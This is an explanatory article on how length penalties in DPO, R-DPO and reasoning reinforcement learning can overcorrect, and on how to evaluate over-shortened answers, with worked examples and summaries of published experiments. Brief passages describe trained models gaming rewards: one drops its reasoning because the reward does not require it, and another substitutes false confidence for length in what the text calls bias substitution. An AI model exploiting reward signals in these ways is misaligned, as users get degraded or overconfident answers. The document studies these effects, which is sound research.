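# When length penalties overcorrect: answers and reasoning made too short in preference and reasoning training

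## What are length penalties for, and when has one gone too far?

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that gives longer outputs lower scores. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a token limit. This procedure doesn't set how long an answer should be, so the model learns that in training. Training on people's preferences between answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check are both common, and both make answers longer. Developers use length penalties to counteract this. The simplest penalty subtracts a constant times the number of tokens from the output's reward. If the constant is too large, the model can leave out material the user needs as well as padding.

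### Training on preferences

Preference training starts from preference pairs. In each pair, a human or automated rater has marked one response to a prompt as chosen and another response to the same prompt as rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores.

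Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly. It gives each response y to a prompt x an implicit reward, a score that comes from the model's own probabilities:

$$s(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The term π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. Training then minimizes the loss

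$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response 20 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected response half as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.30 and 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07. The gap of 0.37 gives a loss of about 0.53, down from 0.69 at the start, when the two models assigned the same probabilities. With a smaller β, the same gap requires larger changes in probability, so the model can drift further from the reference.

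DPO lengthens answers even though its loss has no term for length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two public datasets. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dataset of conversations with an assistant, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of summaries. These differences are only 5% and 8%, but the DPO-trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and longer still when β was small.

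The tilt is an example of length bias, the tendency of judges, reward models or training objectives to favour longer answers more than their quality justifies. According to Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, human raters have this bias and reward models learn it from them. Language models acting as judges have it too. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a model's win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in its answers.

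### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train models without raters. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely copied recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its final answer, and then the answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code against test cases, and rewards a correct result. The reward also includes a simple check that the reasoning sits between the right markers. Each complete output is called a rollout. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each, later raised to 65,536. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), reinforced the rollouts that did better than the rest of their group.

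The reward contained no term for length. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Much of the extra length was clearly useful, but some of it was overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. An early paper on overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), reported that reasoning models used far more tokens than ordinary ones to add 2 and 3.

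In later measurements across five reasoning models, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens were surplus, coming after the model had already reached its final answer. *DyCon* (2026) similarly reports that correct answers typically appear in the first third to first half of the reasoning.

Extra reasoning can also make a model lose the right answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought at every line break, forced the model to answer from each partial chain, and noted where the right answer first appeared. They called any reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the model still ended with the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it didn't. Stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average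 compared with letting the models finish. This is an upper limit, because finding that point requires the answer key and each partial chain gives the model another chance to guess correctly. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. Early stopping methods, which don't use the answer key, cut verbose overthinking by up to half but left harmful overthinking in place.

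### Why length is hard to correct for

Developers can't simply subtract the advantage that longer answers have with raters, because some of it comes from their content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated length from content by rewriting GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 compare the results with the originals. An answer pasted three times over lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. So the judge was mostly rewarding information, which tends to come in longer texts. A penalty that depends only on token count penalizes a repeated paragraph as much as an equally long one that improves the answer.

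The same difficulty arises with reasoning. Min and colleagues tested prompts that ask for brevity, without retraining the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a word budget removed 55.5% of the tokens, close to the share they had found to be surplus, but average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 54.3%. Their own method, which stops the model when its recent steps repeat earlier ones and its answer has settled, removed 28.2% of the tokens and left accuracy at 82.5%. Many tokens were therefore safe to remove, but the word budget also removed some that the model needed.

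The right length also varies with the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request for a simple explanation, where people tend to prefer fuller answers, with a narrow factual question, where they want just the fact. The paper tests two existing corrections that treat all questions alike. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also reduced the reward model's overall accuracy at predicting human choices, from 62.2% to 59.1% with one and 57.9% with the other. On pairs the paper classes as length-sensitive, the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%.

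That last figure needs some care, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. As Zhao and colleagues point out about a similar split, a reward model that ranks by length alone gets every pair right where the chosen response is longer, so part of any decline there comes from no longer relying on length. The language models trained on these rewards provide better evidence. The harsher correction, which balances the training data by length, cut average answer length from 261 to 125, well below the 198 of the model before reinforcement learning. The resulting model lost to the uncorrected one in 45% of comparisons and won 25%. On length-sensitive questions it lost 56% and won 20%, while on the others the results were nearly even. (The judge was GPT-4o, and any bias it has toward longer answers would widen these gaps.) A version that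 adjusted the weight of length to the prompt wrote answers averaging 228 and beat the uncorrected model by 37% to 28%.

### Penalties and normalization

Length normalization is a different operation from a length penalty, although both involve the token count. In preference training it means dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Every token adds a negative number to the total, so a 40-token response whose tokens average −0.5 has a log-probability of −20, against −5 for a 10-token response with the same average. After division both score −0.5. Normalization has removed a handicap on the longer response, which is the opposite of what a penalty does. (SimPO, a preference objective, scores responses in this way.)

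In reinforcement learning, developers often divide the loss of each rollout by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that in GRPO this favours short answers among correct rollouts and long answers among wrong ones. If two correct rollouts of 100 and 400 tokens each have a total credit of +1, the short one gets 0.01 per token and the long one 0.0025. If both are wrong, with −1 each, the long one is penalised less per token. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting longer, which suggests that some of the lengthening usually attributed to better reasoning comes from how the loss is calculated.

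*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the derivation overlooks the extra terms that a longer rollout adds to the sum, as well as to the divisor, but finds the same direction of effect with a different argument. The details of the loss can even reverse the overall trend. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a comparison that changed only the loss function found that GRPO made a model's responses longer during training and a related algorithm, GSPO, made them shorter, though neither loss contained a length penalty.

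### When a correction has gone too far

A length correction overcorrects when it is stronger than the bias it was meant to remove and, as a result, needed content or reasoning is lost. An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a reward model scores each answer at its true quality plus 0.2 points per 100 tokens, and it is given three answers: a complete one, the same answer with 100 tokens of padding, and a terse one that leaves out something the user asked for.

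| Answer | Tokens | True quality | Reward with bias | After a penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens | After 0.3 | After 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 400 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Complete | 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Terse | 200 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Without a penalty, the padded answer wins. A penalty of 0.2 cancels the bias and leaves the padded and complete answers tied. A penalty of 0.3 exceeds the bias but does no harm, because the complete answer wins. At 0.6 the penalty overcorrects, and the terse answer wins. The terse answer overtakes the complete one once the penalty's excess over the bias, multiplied by the difference in length, is greater than the difference in quality.

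Reward models can overcorrect for length before anyone adds a penalty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the correct answers came in two versions, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model favoured the long correct version. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

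Only some short outputs are failures. Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest and how its mass compares with Earth's. "Jupiter, about 318 times Earth's mass" is a concise, complete answer, the kind a length penalty is meant to encourage. "Jupiter" is a terse answer that omits the mass comparison, though it would be enough for someone who wanted only the name. "Jupiter, whose mass is about" is a truncated answer, either because the model produced its end-of-sequence token too early or because a token limit cut it off.

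Missing reasoning is harder to spot. If a model is asked what a jacket cost before a 20% discount brought it down to $80, and it skips the working, it may add 20% to $80 and answer "$96". This looks like a complete answer, but it is wrong. One line of working would have shown that $80 is 80% of the original price, which was therefore $100.

A very short output also doesn't prove that a length penalty caused it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO and no length penalty shrank its responses almost to nothing, because it could earn the reward for a correct answer without writing out any reasoning. But when the reward also graded the reasoning, removing the length penalty made responses grow without limit.

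Even when a length penalty clearly causes a loss, "overcorrection" may be the wrong name for it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell in proportion to length. Its answers got shorter and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped, though its multiple-choice accuracy held. The same training without the penalty caused no such drop. But the model also began to express more confidence, so they class the result as bias substitution, in which training suppresses one bias and the model exploits another. They reserve "overcorrection" for cases where true quality falls and no other bias shifts. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses are not enough to tell bias substitution, overcorrection and successful correction apart. That requires measuring more than length in the trained model's own outputs.

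## How can an over-shortened answer be told from a concise one?

Researchers distinguish concise answers from over-shortened ones by measuring both length and quality. For open-ended requests, the quality measure is usually a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. For mathematics and code, it is accuracy. Either measure can miss harm caused by shortening.

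### Win rates with and without length control

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge and has the usual bias toward longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be concise but complete, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the win rate was 64.3%.

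To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta / \mathrm{sd}(\Delta)\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here q is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, and Δ is the length of that answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by the standard deviation puts Δ on a common scale, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly that model's wins depend on length. The other terms cover the model's general quality and the difficulty of each instruction.

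The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the range of the baseline model's win rate across the three prompts narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The win rate's correlation with model rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

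The correction makes rankings fairer, but it isn't designed to detect answers that are too short. Suppose φ is 1, the model and instruction terms are zero, and every answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, which gives a raw win rate of about 32%. Setting the term to zero raises the win rate to 50%. The 18-point difference could come from the judge's bias against short answers or from a fair penalty for missing content. The regression doesn't measure content, so it removes the difference either way.

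In an extreme test, Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving alone only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the ruined answers were also the short ones and the regression attributed their losses to length. The published version discourages large values of φ, which lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Real overcorrection is much milder, but the correction can inflate a model's score in the same way if the model leaves out content mainly on the instructions where it writes least. If a model shortens every answer by a similar amount, the regression has less variation to work with, so more of any loss should stay in the score.

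Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, had no length control in its original win rate, so both the judge's bias toward longer answers and anything a short answer omitted fully counted against it. Hu and colleagues found that much of the advantage of longer answers comes from the information they contain. The raw win rate counts that advantage in full and length control reduces it, whether or not anyone needed the information.

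If a shortened model keeps its raw win rate against a judge that favors long answers, it probably hasn't lost much. If its length-controlled win rate falls, its answers have probably got worse, not just shorter, though they aren't necessarily less complete. If only the raw rate falls, as often happens when answers get shorter, someone has to read the answers to tell whether they lost anything useful. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the Arena-Hard paper, also reports scores that control for style. With that control, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 75.5 with answers averaging 729 tokens, while a variant without markdown formatting scored 62.5 with answers averaging 574. The lower score could reflect the formatting, the content or an imperfect control.

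### Why one accuracy and one average length are not enough

Accuracy doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but a single accuracy figure can still mislead, and so can an average length. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones across six mathematics benchmarks, even among outputs that finished well within the token limit. Average length can therefore fall because accuracy rises. If a model's right answers take 2,000 tokens and its wrong ones 8,000, its average is 5,000 at 50% accuracy and 4,400 at 60%, although neither kind of answer has become shorter.

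Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, propose two more detailed measurements. During training, they track the lengths of correct and incorrect rollouts separately. Afterwards, they test the model at token limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. In their comparison of penalties, the most aggressive did best at the lowest limit and collapsed at the highest, so testing at only one of those limits would have been misleading.

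Measuring length separately for correct and incorrect rollouts helps show where the shortening occurred. If only the incorrect rollouts get shorter, the model may simply be stopping sooner on problems it can't solve, which doesn't reduce accuracy. Developers usually want shorter correct rollouts, but the average length of these can fall even if the model hasn't become more efficient, because a model that stops solving its hardest problems also loses its longest correct answers. Comparing lengths only on the problems that both models solve avoids this.

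Results also need separating by difficulty, because a loss on a few hard problems may barely change the overall average when most problems are easy. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, an Amazon paper by Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, uses the five difficulty levels that come with the MATH-500 benchmark. Problems can also be sorted by how often the original model solves them, as Wu and colleagues do with their training problems. Comparing another model with the original then requires fresh samples from the original. Some problems count as easy only because the original solved them by luck, and reusing those samples for its score would make any other model seem worse on them.

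Researchers usually sample several answers to each problem. Wu and colleagues sample eight and report Mean@8, the average accuracy, and Pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. A fall in Mean@8 alone suggests that the model has become less reliable on problems it can still solve, while a fall in both suggests that it can no longer solve some problems.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, also measure mode accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. They trained several small models with length penalties of different strengths. With longer outputs, average accuracy often peaked and then levelled off or fell as individual answers became more scattered, but mode accuracy kept rising. Shortening such a model's outputs can therefore raise its average accuracy but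 make it worse for a user who samples many answers and takes the most common one.

### How a token limit can reverse a comparison

Every evaluation sets a limit on output tokens, and a reasoning model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero on that problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that developers often copy the limit from tests of models that don't reason at length.

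The effect can be large. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K and changed only the limit.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Share of outputs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

In a second run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven final answers and produced no new correct ones. Average length rose from 290 to 293 tokens, because most outputs ended within the lower limit. In a separate test with the model's reasoning mode on, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every output, and accuracy was 8.4%.

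A low token limit does the most harm to models that write long answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, which averaged about 6,066 tokens, fell from 72.23% to 53.48% under a limit of 1,024. Ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.92% with an average of 379 tokens, so the same limit would leave most of its answers intact. Reasoning that is cut off can also be worse than no reasoning. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half its usual token budget for a chain of thought, and 53% when it wrote no reasoning.

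In an invented example, a benchmark has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. The original model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy problem and 10,000 on each hard one. After training with a length penalty, it uses 1,000 and 3,500. Developers test both versions with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and then with 16,000.

| Model and limit | Easy solved | Hard solved | Accuracy | Cut off | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
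| Original, 4,000 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 3,000 |
| Shortened, 4,000 | 49 | 19 | 68% | 0% | 2,250 |
| Original, 16,000 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 0% | 6,000 |
| Shortened, 16,000 | 49 | 19 | 68% | 0% | 2,250 |

With a 4,000-token limit, shortening seems to raise accuracy by 18 points. With a 16,000-token limit, it lowers accuracy by 12 points, and 11 of the 12 lost answers are on hard problems. The shortened model's results are the same in both tests, but the original model does better at the higher limit because it has room to finish. The lower limit also makes the shortened outputs look only 25% shorter than the original's, when they are really 62.5% shorter.

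The shortened model is the better choice for someone limited to 4,000 tokens per problem. But the result at that limit doesn't show that it reasons as well as the original, because the limit cut off 50% of the original's outputs and none of the shortened model's.

### The overthinking-adjusted accuracy curve

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a curve of overthinking-adjusted accuracy (OAA), which shows results at many token limits at once. For each threshold t, the curve gives the share of problems the model solves in fewer than t tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues count only thinking tokens, while Rakotonirina and colleagues count the whole response. If the model's input doesn't state the limit, a single run with a generous limit is enough to draw the curve, since any output longer than t would have been cut off at t. In the invented example, the shortened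 model leads at 4,000 tokens, and the original overtakes it just above 10,000.

Both papers reduce the curve to one number, the area under it up to a maximum threshold. A correct answer of L tokens counts at every threshold above L, so the area works out as

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{OAA}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{L_i}{t_{\max}}\right)$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is accuracy with a length penalty built in. A correct answer gets full credit only at zero tokens and none at or beyond the maximum threshold, so a model that fails on a problem needing more tokens than that loses nothing.

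Rakotonirina and colleagues set the maximum at the original model's average length, which is 6,000 tokens in the invented example. The original model gets no credit for its 30 hard problems, so its area score is 33.3%. The shortened model's area score is higher, at 48.8%, even though its accuracy at a generous limit is 12 points lower.

Aggarwal and colleagues guard against this by using the area only on easy questions, where long reasoning adds little. They combine it with plain accuracy on hard tasks using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. Llama-4-Maverick, which does no separate thinking, has an area of 95.7 on easy questions but solves 16.3% of hard tasks, so its combined score is 27.9.

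Rakotonirina and colleagues apply the area to all seven of their benchmarks, including competition mathematics, and argue that it ranks models better when one gives shorter answers and the other is more accurate. On AIME 2025, the area for one model whose answers they shortened rose from 75.8 to 80.0, while its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.4%. The paper's formula can't have produced these areas, because it never gives more than the accuracy, and the original model's average area is 71.6 while its average accuracy is 69.9%. The accuracy and length figures are therefore safer evidence than the ranking by area.

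### Checks that would establish overcorrection

The natural control for a length penalty is a model trained in the same way without it, because a before-and-after comparison can't tell whether the penalty or the rest of the training caused a loss. A series of models with increasing penalties is better still. If a mild penalty removes tokens without lowering accuracy and a stronger one lowers it, the stronger one has gone too far. Nohara and colleagues trained such series for equal numbers of steps. Since short outputs make each step faster, they also compared one model's series at equal computing time, and the strongly penalized versions still did worse.

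The token limit has to be high enough for the original model, which needs the most tokens. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first ran each model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens to see how long its outputs became. Qwen3-4B's longest outputs were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024, so a limit that is ample for GSM8K could be far too low for AIME. Raising the limit further can show whether it is affecting the results. When Nohara and colleagues raised it from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of unfinished outputs and the pattern of results hardly changed, so the limit wasn't what made the longest-writing models less accurate.

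Verma recommends reporting the limit, the distribution of lengths, the share of outputs that reached the limit and the reason each output stopped. The stop reason matters most here, because an output cut off by the limit is a fault of the test, while one the model ended before giving an answer may be the damage the test is meant to detect. The program that extracts final answers also needs checking, since training for brevity may change how a model presents them. Verma scored the same outputs with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%.

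Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many runs. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, but evaluators can list what each one requires before they see any answers, then check each answer against the list without knowing which model wrote it. For the question about the largest planet and its mass, "Jupiter" supplies only one of the two required items. *DiffAdapt* used a language model as a blind judge to look for early endings and logical gaps in shortened reasoning. A model judge is cheaper but may be biased towards longer texts, so people should check a sample of its verdicts. The clearest evidence of overcorrection would be that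 the penalized model omits required items that the control model supplies, and omits more of them as the penalty grows.

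## What happens when R-DPO's length term is set too high?

R-DPO (regularized DPO) adds a length penalty of α per token. Park and colleagues proposed the method after measuring how much DPO lengthens answers. In theory, when α is large, most of the cases in which a longer answer was better have no effect on training. In experiments, R-DPO models have rarely become too brief. Some lost accuracy, but brevity is only one of several possible causes.

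### From a penalty to a loss

DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is the reward behind the raters' choices, |y| is the number of tokens in the response, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The model that does best at this goal is

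$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha |y|}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra token therefore multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β), if the reward and the reference probability stay the same. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the factor is 0.90 for one token and about 1 in 22,000 for 100 tokens. With α at 0.05, it is 0.61 for one token and about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ for 100.

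Solving this equation for r gives the implicit reward s(y) from DPO, plus α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels and leaves the R-DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The plus sign on the length term is correct, even though the term is a penalty. When the chosen response is longer, the length term accounts for part of the rater's choice, so training raises that response's probability less. Two surveys, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), give the term a minus sign. A developer who copied that version would train the model to write longer responses.

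In R-DPO's loss, α is too high when it exceeds the raters' bias toward longer answers. Suppose raters' choices depend on quality plus a bias of b per token. A model that fits those choices exactly has an implicit reward equal to quality minus (α − b) per token, so setting α means assuming how biased the raters are. If they pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when the answers differ by 100 tokens, b is about 0.004. An α of 0.01 would suit raters who pick the longer answer 73% of the time in the same comparison, and an α of 0.05 would suit raters who pick it 99.3% of the time.

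### Which pairs the model learns from

Park and colleagues also describe the length term as a separate learning rate for each pair. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so the weight of a pair in the gradient is

$$\sigma\big(-\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at this point. The table shows the weights when the two responses differ by 100 tokens, calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment.

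| α | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

Suppose one rater preferred full instructions to a version that left out a step, and another preferred a direct answer to a padded one. Both pairs contain useful information. At an α of 0.01, the model learns from both, though more from the pair with the direct answer. At 0.05, the pair with the full instructions has less than a hundredth of the other's weight, so the model gets almost no evidence that including the step was worth the extra length.

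The weights change slowly during training when α is high. At an α of 0.05, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter keeps a weight above 0.5 until the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 5. With β at 0.1, reaching that gap requires the shorter answer's probability relative to the longer one's to grow by a factor of e⁵⁰.

The effect of α depends on the data, because the formula multiplies α by the length difference between responses. When responses differ by 20 tokens, an α of 0.05 gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, the same as an α of 0.01 gives when they differ by 100.

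### Park and colleagues' experiments

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the datasets of assistant conversations and summaries they had used to measure how much DPO lengthens answers. They used β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, sampled each model's answers to 256 prompts, and had GPT-4 compare each answer with the one raters chose in the dataset.

The R-DPO experiments set α to 0, 0.005 or 0.01 for conversations. For summaries, the paper gives conflicting values. One section uses 0.05 and an appendix figure has 0.02 and 0.05, but the section on win rates lists 0.2 and 0.5, which are probably misprints. If the lengths of the two responses in each pair varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens for conversations and 19 for summaries. Multiplying these by α values of 0.01 and 0.05, respectively, gives length terms of about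 1 in both cases, so the two settings are about equally strong. An α of 0.5 would make the term nearly 10 for summaries.

R-DPO shortened answers considerably compared with DPO. Win rates rose slightly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising β also shortens answers, so Park and colleagues compared low-β R-DPO models with DPO models that had a β of 0.5 and wrote answers of about the same length. The R-DPO models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

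These models didn't overcorrect by any obvious measure. They still wrote slightly longer answers on average than the model that preference training started from, and their win rates held up with a judge that tends to favour longer answers. In the paper's sample summaries of a post about an ex-girlfriend who keeps sending messages, the shorter summary leaves out that the writer had decided to cut off contact, but the longer DPO summary gets both people's ages wrong.

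In a separate test, the same team trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded answers from several models. Answers averaged 252 tokens before this training, 276 after DPO, and 269 after R-DPO with α at 0.05 and β at 0.1. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that a judge model grades from 1 to 10, R-DPO scored 6.50 and DPO scored 6.48. An α of 0.05 looks severe from the formula, but R-DPO's answers were only 2.5% shorter than DPO's.

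One reason may be that the penalty acts on the responses in the dataset, and its effect carries over only partly to the responses the model writes. On the dataset's responses, Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward, and a negative correlation when α was high. Among answers the trained models wrote, longer ones still had higher implicit rewards, and length explained 30 to 46% of the variation. Training also stops long before the model reaches the optimum the derivation assumes.

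The paper also describes a two-epoch run on conversations with an α of 0.1, ten times the highest value in its main comparison. Length barely rose during training, the final answers were about half as long as DPO's, and the win rate was higher. If the value is right, this is good evidence that R-DPO tolerates a very large α. But given the other discrepancies, 0.1 could be a misprint for 0.01.

### Does R-DPO damage mathematics?

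Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report the most worrying numbers in *SimPO*, which compares their own method with R-DPO, DPO and several others. They trained Base and Instruct versions of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. For Base, they first taught a raw model to hold conversations, and for Instruct, they started from a model its developer had already tuned. They tried α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for R-DPO, the smallest of which is five times what Park and colleagues used for conversations. They report the best result for each model, but not which α produced it.

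The table gives average answer length on AlpacaEval 2, in characters, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Length at start | DPO | R-DPO | GSM8K at start | DPO | R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,335 | 28.1% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 1,784 | 40.5% | 40.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,529 | 46.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,854 | 68.7% | 49.8% | 43.9% |

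R-DPO's answers were 1 to 10% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rates were between 0.6 points lower and 2.3 points higher. On GSM8K, Llama-3-Instruct lost almost 25 points with R-DPO. The results don't support the conclusion that the length penalty caused this loss by removing the working that the problems needed.

Most of the accuracy loss also occurred without the length penalty. DPO alone lowered Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy from 68.7% to 49.8%, and R-DPO lowered it a further 5.9 points, though its answers were only 1.5% shorter than DPO's. The amount of shortening doesn't match the accuracy loss in the other rows either. With R-DPO, Llama-3-Base's answers were 3.5% shorter than with DPO, and its accuracy was slightly higher. When Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with preference labels from a better reward model, the gap between DPO and R-DPO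 narrowed to 1.5 points.

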